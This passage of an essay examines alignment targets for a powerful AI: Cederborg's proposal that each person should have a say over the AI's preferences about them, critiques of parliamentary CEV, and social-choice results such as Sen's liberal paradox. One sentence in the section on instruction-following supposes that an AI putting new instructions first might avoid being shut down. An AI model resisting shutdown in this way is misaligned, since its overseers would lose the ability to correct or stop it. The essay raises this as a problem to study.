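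The parliament is Cederborg's best evidence against this kind of optimism. Given a population of mostly friendly people, it would produce an AI that punishes most of them, so a friendly majority doesn't guarantee a friendly AI. It also looked reasonable for years. ThomasCederborg writes in a forum biography that nobody noticed the flaw for over a decade. That is true counting from Bostrom's 2009 proposal, though Yudkowsky's page applying it to CEV dates from 2016. Steve can't infer from one failure how often such proposals go wrong, but it does suggest that he shouldn't trust one just because it sounds fair.

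There is also a gap between having no reason to expect help and facing a very bad bet. If Steve knew nothing at all, he might put the chance of a hostile AI at one half, and whether that is a bad bet depends on the stakes. Yudkowsky's negative skew supplies the missing piece. Let no AI at all count as zero, and take his ratio of 100 units of possible harm to 1 unit of possible good. If *p* is the chance of hostility, the launch is a bad bet for him when

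$$100p > 1-p$$

That is true for any *p* above 1/101, or about 1%. If the possible harm were no larger than the possible good, he could accept any chance below 50%. People who disagree about how bad the worst outcome could be will therefore disagree about how much evidence of goodwill Steve needs.

Designers might also try to secure goodwill by building an AI that wants each person's life to go well. This gives her back some influence if "well" means well by her own standards. If it means well by the designers' standards, the AI's treatment of Ruth depends on whether they object to things like dressing gowns. But the modified parliament allows kind preferences about Steve whether he approves or not. If Cederborg considers that design acceptable, he can't also think that Steve needs a say over every preference about him. Steve might need influence only over the preferences that could do him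 serious harm.

### Dave's knuckles

Cederborg uses *group AI* for any AI that one could describe as doing what a group wants. The term covers every version of CEV and the majority-vote AI that Elon Musk once advocated in a tweet. Cederborg concludes that no group AI can have SPADI, however its designers define the group.

An example from the discussion of his 2025 post involves Dave, who cracks his knuckles. Everyone else on Earth wants him to stop, though nobody hates him or wants to punish him, and Dave wants to carry on. An AI that does what humanity wants will presumably try to change him, because he is one person among eight billion. If it leaves him alone because he objects, one man has overruled everybody else, and it seems odd to call this doing what humanity wants.

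This argument depends on what counts as doing what a group wants. Suppose an AI gives Dave ten billion votes on questions about his own knuckles, and gives everyone else the same privilege over theirs. In social choice theory, this is still an aggregation rule. Cederborg would say that the resulting AI no longer does what the group wants. He can define his term that way, but then it is true by definition that no group AI has SPADI, and the claim adds no evidence that AI systems without SPADI are dangerous. That evidence has to come from the argument from Steve's point of view.

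The definition also makes a strange distinction. In the comments, Cederborg says that a parliament stops being a group AI if its designers remove people's wish to make others suffer, even though this gives Dave no influence over anything. Yet he counts CEV as a group AI when extrapolation removes the same wish by making people think for longer.

A group might also value autonomy. Suppose each of the others would gain 0.1 points if Dave stopped, but would lose 0.3 if an AI made him stop against his will. An AI that adds up utilities would then leave Dave alone. If he tired of the habit and asked for help, the others would no longer object to the AI interfering, so it would help him. Dave's own wish appears to decide what the AI does, even though this is plainly a group AI.

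Cederborg replies that the two kinds of AI merely happen to behave the same way here. Dave is safe because other people happen to dislike coercion. If that dislike fell from 0.3 to 0.05, the AI would coerce him, and he would have had no say in the change. Elsewhere Cederborg asks for this influence to be part of the initial dynamic, the procedure that runs first, so he clearly wants people to have a say that doesn't depend on the rest of humanity's approval.

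He is right that Dave's position is insecure. But citizens whose freedom of speech rests on a constitution that a large majority could amend are in a similar position, and few of them would say they have no freedom of speech. Dave likewise has a say, even though others could revoke it. Its value depends on how likely they are to revoke it, and if the AI can't easily be switched off, Dave might reasonably want better odds than a citizen would.

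### How much influence is "meaningful"

One vote among eight billion already gives Steve some influence, but Cederborg clearly wants him to have more. One could measure Steve's influence by holding everyone else's preferences fixed, varying his, and calculating the percentage of the AI's preferences about him that change. A score of 0% would mean no influence, and 100% would mean sole control. Cederborg's definition sets no threshold for "meaningful" influence.

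A simple count could also mislead. An AI might let Steve decide 99 of its 100 preferences about him, including the colour of his socks, but let everyone else decide whether to punish him. A better measure would give more weight to the preferences that matter more to Steve. The designers would then need to measure how strongly he feels about each one, the same problem that arises in adding up utilities.

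### When a preference refers to someone

Cederborg's fanatics have nothing against Steve in particular. In a reply under *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg explains that they would want the same thing even if every heretic were deleted from their memories. They think an AI that lets heretics go unpunished is unethical, and they don't want an unethical AI to decide the fate of the world. Read literally, this preference is about AI systems, so a filter that only checked for Steve's name would let it through, and Steve would be punished. The filter therefore has to catch preferences about any category Steve belongs to, and preferences that can be satisfied only by doing something to him.

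But a test based on effects counts too many preferences as being about other people. If Steve lights his wood stove, his neighbour breathes the smoke. Steve's wish to heat his house would then count as a preference about the neighbour, who could veto it, and the neighbour's wish for clean air would count as a preference about Steve, who could veto that too. Almost everything people do affects somebody else a little, so people could again veto bus routes on the other side of the world.

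In a later comment, Cederborg suggests giving Steve a say over the demands that refer *only* to him. The rule would then not cover the stove, but Bill could get around it by demanding to watch Steve suffer, since that demand refers to both of them.

In a less sinister case, a mother wants her grown son to live nearby, partly because she thinks he is lonely and partly because she wants company in her old age. The modified parliament gives him no veto over the part about his loneliness, because it counts as concern for his well-being. The part about her old age may be a preference about her own life, which the rule doesn't cover. If the son wants to live abroad, it is unclear what protection he has.

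### People who can't speak for themselves

Cederborg's 2023 rule applies to each person the AI takes its goal from. An infant might be one of them, but she can't approve or object. The AI could consult the adult she will become, but what that adult is like depends on how other people raise her. The dead have no protection unless the designers include them, so a woman who wanted her letters burnt would have to rely on the living. Nobody can consult people who don't exist yet, although the AI's preferences might determine whether they exist and what they are like.

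This last omission could be dangerous. Cederborg illustrates how bad the fanatics' lesser punishment could be by imagining an AI that creates 10^15 new minds for each heretic, designs them so that he will care about them as much as possible, and tortures them. If a fanatic wants this in order to hurt Steve, he has a preference about Steve, and the filter removes it. But a person might want to create minds and torment them for reasons unrelated to any existing person. The filter would not remove that preference, because the victims weren't among the people the AI started from. SPADI for existing people would therefore not protect these new minds from anyone whose delegate could bargain to have them tormented.

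### Whether anyone will build such an AI

Seth Herd, a commenter, argued that developers will build AI that follows instructions. Cederborg replied that such an AI could still lead to a group AI later. They then discussed how much the first AI would help in choosing the second one's goal.

Cederborg thinks nobody can delegate this choice to an AI. People disagree about what the goal should be and about how to resolve that disagreement. To report the right answer, an AI would already need a rule for resolving it, and choosing that rule is the task the designers were trying to delegate. He compares this to expecting Clippy, a stock example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, to discover that it has the wrong goal.

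Cederborg also sees a risk in using an obedient AI as an adviser. In his example, a man called Allan asks it about possible goals, and its answers rely on its designers' definition of what it means to explain something. If that definition fails on this subject, Allan might become convinced that he must build parliamentary CEV. Cederborg says there is no chance that the AI would notice the mistake.

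That seems too strong. Finding the flaw in the parliament means predicting what the delegates would agree to, and an AI can do that without caring about the result. If it told Allan that most people's delegates would vote for their own punishment, Allan could object himself. Cederborg's more modest claim, that nobody can be sure an adviser will help enough, is easier to defend and is enough for his argument.

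There might not be much time for advice either. Cederborg imagines that an obedient AI has shut down all rival projects and takes orders only from the UN Security Council. The five permanent members have agreed on a goal for its successor but want to study it further. Then a new political movement looks likely to take over one of the five governments and permanently block the plan with its veto. The current leaders might launch the successor before anybody has checked what it would do to Ruth.

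Herd accepts that studying alignment targets is valuable, but he would begin with instruction-following, because that is roughly what developers are aiming for now. He thinks it has unexamined problems of its own. For example, an AI that puts new instructions ahead of old ones might avoid being shut down, since it couldn't receive new instructions after that. He mainly disagrees about what to work on first, and his argument doesn't settle whether Ruth would need a say if someone did build an AI that serves everyone.

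A reviewer of the 2023 post liked Cederborg's analysis but didn't expect the goals of a real superintelligent AI to be nearly as clean and analysable as parliamentary CEV. If the reviewer is right, designers may not be able to tell which of an AI's preferences are about Steve, let alone whether he influenced them.

### Whose values choose the rule

Another commenter, Noosphere89, argues that combining the values of thousands of people requires settling their disagreements, which in turn requires value judgments. Noosphere89 concludes that an AI nominally aligned with society would actually be aligned with what its designer thinks is good.

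Cederborg agrees that a population has no wants of its own until somebody picks a rule for resolving its disagreements. But he denies that every proposal for a group AI is really a proposal for an AI that does what one person wants, and he suggests a way to tell the two apart. Suppose Steve warns a designer that her AI will be bad for individuals if it works, and she replies that if it turns out bad for individuals, it hasn't worked. Cederborg argues that she must have a group AI in mind, because nobody would claim that doing what one person wants can never hurt anyone else. Her reply is evidence only of what she believes she is building, though, and Noosphere89's objection is about what she would actually build.

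Cederborg argues that a group AI can serve the group faithfully and still be terrible for its members. He compares the members to the cells of a man, Gregg, who wants to upload his mind to a computer and doesn't want his cells to survive. An AI that works as Gregg intends will kill all of them. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because a group AI gets its goal from the members' own preferences, including those about themselves, whereas nobody works out what Gregg wants by asking his cells. Ruth's preferences are counted even if she is outvoted.

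Noosphere89's objection also applies to SPADI. Someone has to decide that Dave's knuckles are his own business and that wood smoke is not only Steve's, and those are value judgments too. People may accept them more easily, because the designer decides only who settles the matter of Dave's knuckles and leaves the answer to Dave. A designer who picks a voting rule for everything also influences the answer.

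### Whether CEV is a question or an answer

In February 2024, Cederborg argued with Vladimir Nesov, another writer on the forum LessWrong, about what "CEV" means. Nesov uses the term for whatever turns out to be the right thing to aim at. He sees Yudkowsky's published versions as provisional attempts to describe it, and holds that a version that isn't worth aiming at isn't a properly constructed CEV. He also thinks an AI should be cautious about pursuing any provisional version too hard and should remain open to correction.

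Cederborg responded with a story about John, who wants to build parliamentary CEV. Whenever someone shows John that it would lead to a disaster, he says the extrapolation must have been done badly and that true parliamentary CEV is good by definition. John's project also has safety features that might let him try again. Cederborg thinks Nesov is making the same kind of mistake as John, because both have defined their target in a way that rules out any criticism of it. The safety features don't help anyone choose a target, since engineers could add them to any design, including the modified parliament.

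Much of this dispute is about what "CEV" means. If CEV names a question, SPADI could be a condition on the answer, and Nesov's position doesn't rule that out. Cederborg allows that an AI with SPADI might be "something like CEV", in the way that an orca is something like a shark. But the meaning matters in practice, because a team that thinks it already has the answer, apart from the details, may not look for conditions that the answer has to meet.

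Nesov also pointed out that a single goal can specify different outcomes for different people. Cederborg answered that the fanatics' punishment does this. The AI in his thought experiment studies each heretic and arranges a separate place to hurt that person. An AI that pays close attention to Steve as an individual is good for him only if its goal includes good outcomes for him.

### Removing hostility or giving people a say

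The longest argument about the proposal took place under the 2025 post, from February to May of that year. It began with Cederborg's claim that an AI limited to changes that leave nobody worse off will find none. A commenter gave a counterexample with nine heretics and one fanatic, who gains a point for each cake they receive and loses a point for each cake a heretic receives. If the AI gives the fanatic eleven cakes and each heretic one, the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2 points, so everyone is better off.

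Cederborg replied with a hypothetical person, Bob, who can't be won over with cake. Bob believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and he would rather have no such AI than one that neglects this duty. One Bob and one heretic who objects to punishment are enough to rule out every action the AI could take. The commenter put the chance of this kind of deadlock at 20%, partly because extrapolated delegates might find an ingenious way around it. The commenter later accepted Cederborg's reasoning for the case in which "worse off" means worse off than in a world without the AI, and proposed other starting points.

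The commenter also cited survey results about malevolence, in which over 16% of respondents agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them, and over 20% said they would take a punch so that someone they disliked would get two. Agreeing with a survey statement has no consequences for respondents, so these figures probably overstate malevolence. But even if only one in sixteen of that 16% meant it, they would make up 1% of the population, the same share that could steal the entire future in Yudkowsky's example.

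These results led the commenter to suggest that the delegates start to bargain only after the wish for others to be worse off has been removed. People could still want Dave to stop cracking his knuckles, but could no longer want him to suffer. The commenter thought this was roughly equivalent to SPADI.

Cederborg disagreed, and his reply may be the best argument for his proposal. He describes George, who would quite like heretics to be in whatever situation would make George feel the most regret. George's wish doesn't mention their suffering or what they want, so a filter for malice might well miss it. Granting it could still be horrible for them, and George's delegate in the parliament could get a great deal in return for giving it up. The designers could add George's wish to the list of forbidden preferences, but other people will want terrible things for reasons that no designer has thought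 of. If Steve had a say over preferences about himself, he could refuse George's plan because of what it would do to him, without needing a list of bad motives.

That advantage depends on recognising that George's wish is about Steve, so SPADI replaces the problem of listing bad motives with the problem of deciding whom each preference is about. The new problem may be easier, because George's wish at least mentions heretics. Unlike a filter for malice, SPADI would also protect Dave from people who only want to improve him.

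Some conflicts don't involve preferences about anyone. Cederborg describes two men, Intef and Ahmose, who care about ancient Egyptian temples. Builders once used the stones of an older temple to make a newer one, which was later destroyed too. Intef believes that a powerful AI has a duty to rebuild the older temple from those stones, and Ahmose believes the same about the newer one. Each would rather have no AI than one that fails in this duty. Neither man wishes anyone harm, and most people would be happy with either temple. If every action needs everyone's consent, these two men can stop the AI from doing anything. SPADI wouldn't settle their quarrel, because the stones aren't part of either man's life the way Dave's knuckles are part of Dave's life.

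## Sen's liberal paradox: whether such rights can be consistent

Suppose Dave has the final say over his knuckles, Ruth over her mornings, and everyone else over something of their own. The AI then has to fit all these decisions into one set of goals. The economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that this can be impossible even if only two people have such a right, each over a single choice.

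Sen had ordinary freedoms in mind, such as sleeping on your belly when nosy neighbours would rather you slept on your back. He required very little freedom because if a tiny amount leads to a contradiction, any larger amount does too.

### The theorem and its proof

Sen considers rules that turn people's preferences into a social ranking with at least one best option. He asks for three things:

- *Unrestricted preferences.* The rule has to work whatever people happen to want.
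- *The Pareto condition.* If everyone prefers one option to another, the ranking puts it higher.
- *Minimal liberalism.* At least two people are each *decisive* over one pair of options. Whichever of the two a person prefers ranks higher, whatever anyone else wants.

No rule can do all three. The Pareto condition is much milder than restricting an AI to Pareto improvements. It only forbids the AI from choosing an option when everyone would prefer another available one.

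Sen's example is about *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that many people once thought obscene. Suppose the town's AI has one copy to deliver. Either Prude reads it (*a*), Lewd reads it (*b*), or no one does (*c*).

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | *c* (no one reads) | *a* (Prude reads) | *b* (Lewd reads) |
| Lewd | *a* (Prude reads) | *b* (Lewd reads) | *c* (no one reads) |

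Prude would dislike reading the book, but he would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it, because he worries about its effect on Lewd. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would enjoy having Prude read it even more.

1. Whether Prude reads the book or no one does is Prude's business, so *c* ranks above *a*.
2. Whether Lewd reads it or no one does is Lewd's business, so *b* ranks above *c*.
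3. Both men prefer *a* to *b*, so *a* ranks above *b*.

$$a \succ b \succ c \succ a$$

Whatever the AI does with the book, it ranks another option higher. The same is true if other people live in the town and they all prefer *a* to *b* as well.

The two rights in this example share an option, but rights can conflict without sharing one. In a case by Julian Blau, one man decides between *x* and *y* and another decides between *z* and *w*. From best to worst, the first man ranks the options *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*, and the second ranks them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*. Their rights put *x* above *y* and *z* above *w*. Both men prefer *w* to *x* and *y* to *z*, so the combined ranking is circular, with *x* above *y*, *y* above *z*, *z* above *w*, and *w* above *x*. If two people are decisive over the same pair, their rights conflict whenever they disagree about it.

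*A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) points out that the men's choices in Sen's story aren't independent, since at most one of them can read the book. A second copy removes this dependence by adding the option that both read, which Prude likes least and Lewd likes most, but the problem remains. Whatever the other does, Prude prefers not to read and Lewd prefers to read, so their rights still lead to *b*, even though both men prefer *a*.

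Weaker rights also fail once they are strong enough to protect both men. Suppose the AI adds up utilities, but multiplies a man's points by *k* when a choice affects only his own reading. Prude gives *c* 10 points, *a* 6 and *b* 0. Lewd gives *a* 10, *b* 6 and *c* 0. Prude can avoid the book only if 4*k* exceeds Lewd's 10, and Lewd can read it only if 6*k* exceeds Prude's 10. With *k* at 2, Lewd's right works but Prude has to read. With *k* at 3, both rights work, but the AI's ranking is circular, with *c* above *a*, *a* above *b* and *b* above *c*.

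### When the rights themselves clash

The philosopher Allan Gibbard found a harder case in 1974. Mia and Dan each choose a white or a yellow shirt. Mia wants their shirts to match, and Dan wants them to differ. Each is decisive over their own shirt.

If both wear white, Dan would rather wear yellow, so Dan in yellow and Mia in white ranks higher. Mia would then rather wear yellow too, so both in yellow ranks higher still. Dan would now prefer white, and once he has changed, so would Mia, which brings them back to where they started. Their rights alone produce this contradiction, and the Pareto condition plays no part because they never agree about anything.

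Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, a collection of his papers, explains that rights will clash under some set of preferences if they contain a *critical loop*, a chain of protected pairs that belongs to more than one person and leads back to its starting point. Without such a loop, the rights are always compatible with each other, although unanimous preferences can still conflict with them.

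Gibbard's first remedy was to protect only *unconditional* preferences. Dan is decisive over his shirt if he prefers yellow whatever Mia wears, but not if his preference depends on what she wears. Suzumura proves that rights limited in this way never contradict each other. But people lose protection for wishes that depend on someone else, as Ruth would if she wanted to sit in her garden only when the man across the road was out. The rule also doesn't resolve the conflict over the book, because Prude and Lewd both have unconditional preferences about their own reading.

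### Waiving and trading rights

Gibbard next proposed letting rights lapse when using them would backfire. If Prude insisted on not reading the book, Lewd would use his own right and read it, which Prude likes even less than reading it himself. Prude does better to waive his right, so the AI gives him the book.

Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen's objection that it is hard to see what is illiberal about Prude reading the book when he and Lewd agree that he should. Cohen calls this outcome their joint first preference, but Prude would most like no one to read the book, and agrees to read it only because Lewd otherwise would. Still, people often make agreements of this kind, and few would want an AI to forbid them.

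Gibbard's rule can also produce odd results. Mr A wants white bedroom walls and Mr B wants yellow ones, but each cares even more about having his own favourite colour on the other's walls. Under the rule both men waive their rights, so Mr A sleeps in a yellow room and Mr B in a white one. Suzumura finds this hard to accept. It would be less strange if the two men had agreed to it, but the rule bases the waivers on their rankings alone. An AI that worked this way could tell Ruth that she had given up her mornings because, according to its model of her, she would have wanted to.

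A seemingly small improvement to the rule can also make it impossible to satisfy. The economist Jerry Kelly proposed that a person should waive a right only if using it would leave them strictly worse off, and keep it if they would be neither better nor worse off. Suzumura proved that no rule can satisfy Kelly's version for every possible set of preferences.

An AI designer could take the simpler approach of letting rights hold until their owners explicitly trade them. The AI could also enforce the bargain, making sure that Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't buy his own copy. But people who can make stronger threats would get better terms. Lewd might not want to read the book, and might claim that he does to make Prude read it.

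### Taking rights out of the ranking

*Liberty and welfare* (2010) explains that Sen's liberty condition constrains rules for ranking social states. Robert Nozick thought rights didn't belong in such a ranking. In his view, people use their rights to fix features of the world, and a social ranking can only choose among the options that remain. Prude decides not to read the book, which removes *a*, and Lewd decides to read it, which removes *c*. Only *b* remains, so the AI has nothing left to rank.

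Nozick's approach gives a consistent answer, but both men would have preferred *a*. It also leaves the AI's preferences unchanged. If the AI still ranks *a* above *b*, it has a reason to persuade Prude to take the book before he exercises his right. A designer could use the approach to limit an AI's actions, but it would not be enough to give people influence over the AI's goals.

Peter Gärdenfors, and later Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Suzumura, described rights as permitted moves in a game. Brunel and Salles treat work on these *game forms* as separate from Sen's approach. Suppose Mia and Dan may each wear white or yellow, and the outcome depends on both choices. They dress in separate rooms and both come out in white. Dan is disappointed because, given Mia's white shirt, he would rather have worn yellow. On the game-form account, nobody has violated his right, because he was free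 to wear yellow. Under Sen's definition, his right would have been violated, because he prefers an outcome that differs only in his own shirt.

Game forms therefore guarantee people a choice without guaranteeing them the result they want. The rules of the game can greatly affect that result. If Mia sees Dan's shirt before she dresses, she will always match it, but if Dan sees hers first, their shirts will never match. A town AI that decided whose laundry came back first would determine whether they matched without changing anyone's rights.

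The conflict with unanimity also remains. With two copies of the book, Prude does best by not reading and Lewd does best by reading, whatever the other does, but both like the result less than *a*. Suzumura credits the economist Ben Fine with noticing the resemblance to the *prisoners' dilemma*, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off.

An AI designer could adopt game forms fairly easily if people make the moves themselves. Game forms fit less well with CEV, where the AI predicts what better-informed people would choose. Dan may feel that he has had no choice if a model of him picked the shirt.

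### Giving up unanimity

Sen concluded that society shouldn't always do what everyone prefers, because it matters why they prefer it. He later suggested that people might choose not to have all their preferences counted. The Pareto condition applies only when everyone agrees, so one person leaving out a preference can be enough to avoid the conflict with individual rights.

In Suzumura's version, a *liberal* insists only on preferences that are compatible with what other people want in their own protected matters. The two men's rights put *b* above *c* and *c* above *a*, so they imply that *b* should rank above *a*. If Prude is a liberal, he withdraws his preference for *a* over *b*, so the two men no longer count as unanimous and Lewd gets the book. In Blau's case, the result depends on who shows restraint and on which of several possible rankings that person uses to decide what to withdraw.

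A designer who didn't want to rely on volunteers could have the AI ignore all meddling preferences. Either way, the AI will sometimes choose an outcome that everyone likes less than another. With the points above, Prude gets 0 when he could have had 6, and Lewd gets 6 when he could have had 10.

Suzumura also tried keeping the Pareto condition and limiting the rights on grounds of fairness. In his version of Blau's case, the second man has a disability and is worse off than the first man under every option. The first man's right to *x* over *y* lapses because *x* would leave the second man in the worst position of all, and the AI chooses *y*. This approach requires comparing how well off different people are, and Sen and Kelly had thought such comparisons would help little with the paradox.

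Very little protection remains. Suzumura's condition guarantees Ruth's right only if respecting it leaves the worst-off person in town better off than overriding it would. If that person is a hospital patient who has never heard of her, her mornings make no difference to him, so she loses the guarantee.

### How often the conflict arises

The theorem shows only that some combinations of preferences lead to a contradiction. If Lewd cared more about reading the book himself than about making Prude read it, both rights would hold without contradiction. A designer might therefore accept the risk if such conflicts were rare.

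Dougherty and Edward, in *The Probability of Sen's Liberal Paradox*, used simulations to estimate how rare these contradictions are. They placed people and 50 options at random on a square and assumed that each person prefers options closer to their own position. They then gave each person the right to decide between the options in some randomly chosen pairs, and checked whether these rights and any unanimous preferences led to a contradiction. They ran 500,000 trials for each case.

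| Number of people | 1 protected pair each | 10 protected pairs each | 20 protected pairs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5% | 67.6% | 94.7% |
| 41 | 27.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 60 | 70.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

These figures are probably a poor guide to rights over personal matters. The pairs are random, so Dave could be decisive between two options that differ in Ruth's mornings and the bus timetable. With 60 people and 20 pairs each, individuals dictate 1,200 of the 1,225 possible comparisons. The Pareto condition also has little effect on the results for larger groups. Everyone agreed on about 432 pairs when there were three people, but on only 3.7 when there were 41, so most of the conflicts in the larger groups were between one right and another.

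Dougherty and Edward's other model is closer to what Sen had in mind. Three people each decide whether to sleep on their back or belly, which gives eight possible combinations, and every ranking of the eight is equally likely. They found a contradiction in 66.6% of trials. They call their results preliminary, and they had time for only this one version of the model.

Much of that 66.6% comes from how the model generates preferences. The three rights settle 12 pairs of combinations, and each pair is equally likely to go either way. Of the 4,096 possible patterns, only 1,862 contain no cycle, so the rights contradict each other about 55% of the time even without the Pareto condition. This happens because random rankings produce unusual preferences, with only one person in eight having a favourite position that doesn't depend on how the other two are sleeping. If everyone had one, the rights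 would never clash with each other, and only conflicts with the Pareto condition would remain.

Such conflicts may be much rarer. Dougherty and Edward cite Blau's finding that with two people and four options, only 4 of 752 possible configurations of preferences cause a conflict. Nobody has measured how often people's actual preferences cause one.

Even if the paradox rarely arises, that may not be enough for someone who wants a secure right. In philosophy, *republican* freedom means not being at the mercy of other people's power, even if they happen to be kind. Dave lacks it if he can crack his knuckles only because everyone else currently dislikes coercion. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that this kind of freedom also runs into a version of Sen's paradox, and that assuming people have convenient preferences doesn't easily solve the problem. A right that holds only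 under those preferences still depends on what other people want.

### Rights when the outcome is uncertain

An AI will rarely know exactly what its actions will lead to, so it also has to rank gambles. Nakamura, in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025, revised 2026), combines a liberalism condition with a Pareto condition for outcomes that are certain. Under the liberalism condition, if a choice matters to only one person and she finds one gamble at least as good as another, the social ranking must place the first at least as high as the second.

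Nakamura shows that the two conditions are compatible. This doesn't contradict Sen, because Nakamura's liberalism condition applies only when everyone else is indifferent. Prude cares whether Lewd reads the book, so the condition doesn't protect Lewd. It doesn't protect Ruth either, because three hundred neighbours have preferences about her dressing gown.

Even these modest rights cause difficulties when people's beliefs differ. Suppose Ruth puts the chance of rain at 30% and her sister puts it at 40%. The AI has to use Ruth's odds for gambles that affect only Ruth and her sister's odds for gambles that affect only her sister, but it has a single set of odds for everything. It can meet both requirements only by giving one sister no weight, which makes it indifferent to anything that affects that sister alone.

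Nakamura extends this result to people with vaguer beliefs, who find some probabilities more plausible than others. Somebody still gets zero weight unless there is at least one estimate that everyone considers most plausible. If Ruth's most plausible estimates run from 25% to 35% and her sister's run from 30% to 40%, the AI can give weight to both sisters, but only because their ranges overlap.

The ignored sister still formally has her right, because the condition requires only that the AI not rank her preferred gamble lower. An AI that gives no weight to what happens to her will never rank it lower. Designers who want to give people a real say would need a stronger condition.

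### Models trained on human ratings

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Sen's theorem to language models trained on people's judgments of the models' answers. Mishra concludes that no democratic version of this training can respect every user's private preferences, and recommends building models for particular groups of users.

The paper's example has two raters and three possible outputs:

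- Output 1 states that a political party is fascist.
- Output 2 states that it isn't.
- Output 3 states that the party's agenda is complicated and fits neither description.

Rater A strongly dislikes the party but would rather stay neutral than reveal a political bias, and ranks the outputs 3, 1, 2. Rater B is happy to defend the party, and ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that liberal values require ranking output 3 above output 1 for A's sake and output 2 above output 3 for B's sake, which leads to an inconsistency.

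These rankings don't produce Sen's cycle, because the order 2, 3, 1 respects both claims and the only preference the raters share, which is for 3 over 1. To reproduce the cycle, B would have to rank the outputs 1, 2, 3. Both raters would then prefer 1 to 2, but B's favourite output would be the statement that B most disagrees with. Lewd has a reason for a ranking like that, since he enjoys making Prude read, but it is hard to think of one for B.

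The mistake doesn't affect the theorem, but the example has a deeper problem. A model's statement about a political party goes to everyone who asks, so it isn't personal to whoever rated it. Rater A may have a right to keep quiet about politics, but that doesn't include a right to decide what the model tells other people. The usual training method also gives every rater the same weight, so no rater has a decisive say, and this is enough to explain why one rater can't protect a private preference, without Sen's theorem.

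Another of Mishra's examples fits the theorem better. A student using a chatbot in class might not want to encounter language that she considers racist. What the chatbot says to her can be a private matter, as long as it can answer other students differently. Sen's conflict could still arise if one student cared more about what another student read than about the answers she received herself. But it wouldn't arise in every class, so Mishra's claim that such training will always violate somebody's private preferences is stronger than what Sen proved.

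Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, respond differently to impossibility results. They accept that no procedure can turn every set of preferences into a complete and sensible social ranking, and suggest aligning AI with a partial ranking instead. For example, society may agree that A is better than B and C without agreeing on how to rank B and C. They see rights as a common way of expressing a partial ranking, because rights settle certain questions and leave the rest open.

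This seems a better model for Ruth's say than Mishra's. The AI could have a settled view that her mornings are her own without any view on bus routes. But a partial ranking doesn't by itself avoid Sen's paradox. In the book example, each of the three comparisons rests on an agreed principle, and together they form a circle. The designers would still have to leave one comparison out.

Korinek and Balwit would also base the ranking on universal or nearly universal agreement. Ruth would keep her right only while almost everyone accepted it, which puts her in the same position as Dave. An AI could choose any of the options that the ranking left unranked.

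### A veto or a part of the goal

Despite Sen's theorem, everyone can have a veto over the AI's preferences about them, even if all eight billion people are like Mia and Dan. The AI could start with any consistent ranking that respects unanimity, such as a ranking by total utility. Each person could then cancel any of the AI's preferences about her that she disagrees with, leaving the AI indifferent between the two options. This can't create a cycle, because it only removes preferences from a ranking that had no cycle. It can't violate the Pareto condition either, because nobody cancels a preference that she shares.

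But a veto gives people much less than a decisive right. With the points used earlier, *a* gets 16 in total, *c* gets 10 and *b* gets 6. Prude cancels the AI's preference for *a* over *c*, and Lewd cancels its preference for *c* over *b*. The AI still prefers *a* to *b*, as both men do, so it may give the book to Prude or to no one, but not to Lewd. Despite his veto, Prude could still get the book for an incidental reason, such as the delivery van passing his house.

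To give people more than this, designers could divide the AI's goal into parts and let each person write the part about themselves. Prude writes that he doesn't read the book, Lewd writes that he does, and the AI gives it to Lewd. This would satisfy Cederborg's SPADI condition, and it applies Nozick's idea to the AI's goal as well as its actions.

The parts people write have to be compatible, which limits what they can ask for. Mia can ask for a white shirt but not for one the same colour as Dan's, because Dan could ask for a different colour from hers, and the AI couldn't satisfy both. Two patients can't both assign themselves the clinic's only nine o'clock slot, so the AI would need an ordinary rule for allocating such things.

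So the theorem allows a universal say, but not one that also guarantees whatever everyone prefers. The preferences that go unmet can be kind as well as nosy. Suppose two friends smoke, and each would rather smoke than quit but cares more about the other's health. Each writes "I smoke" into their own part of the goal, and the AI keeps them both supplied, even though each would have preferred that they both quit. They could still both quit by making a pact, if the AI let them bind themselves to it.

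## Discounting other people's preferences about a person

Designers could also protect Ruth without letting her write any part of the AI's goal. The AI would still add up everyone's preferences, but it would give less weight, or none, to other people's preferences about her. Economists and philosophers developed several versions of this idea without AI in mind. Many of them wanted to fix utilitarianism, which in its usual form ranks outcomes by total welfare or preference satisfaction and so counts a sadist's pleasure as a benefit.

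### Russell's coefficients

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, divides a person's preferences into those about her own well-being and those about other people's. If the world contained only Alice and Bob, Alice's utility would be

$$U_{\text{Alice}} = w_{\text{Alice}} + C \times w_{\text{Bob}}$$

Here $w$ is a person's own well-being (shelter, warmth, safety and so on), and the coefficient $C$ measures how much Alice cares about Bob. If $C$ is positive, she will give up some of her own well-being to help him. If it is zero, she is selfish. If it is negative, she is happier when he is worse off, even if she gets nothing else out of it, which Russell calls *negative altruism*.

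Suppose Bob has three neighbours, and the town's AI could close a bus stop that only he uses. Closing it would save nothing and would lower Bob's well-being by 4 points. It would affect the neighbours only through their feelings about him.

| Each neighbour's coefficient | Change for Bob | Change for the three neighbours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −4 | +6 | +2 |
| 0 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| +0.5 | −4 | −6 | −10 |

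If the neighbours dislike Bob, each gains 2 from closing the stop, so the AI closes it. If the designers set the negative coefficients to zero, the total from closing it is −4, so the AI leaves it open.

Bob's well-being is counted in the total once for himself and once more, multiplied by a coefficient, for each neighbour. Its weight is therefore 1 plus the sum of the coefficients. In the first row, this is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. When the weight is negative, anything that harms only Bob raises the total, so the AI has a reason to keep looking for ways to hurt him.

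Shrinking the coefficients helps only when few neighbours hold such preferences. Even at a tenth of their original size, the coefficients would make Bob's weight negative if he had more than 20 such neighbours. The legal scholar Howard Chang therefore argues in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) for excluding these preferences completely.

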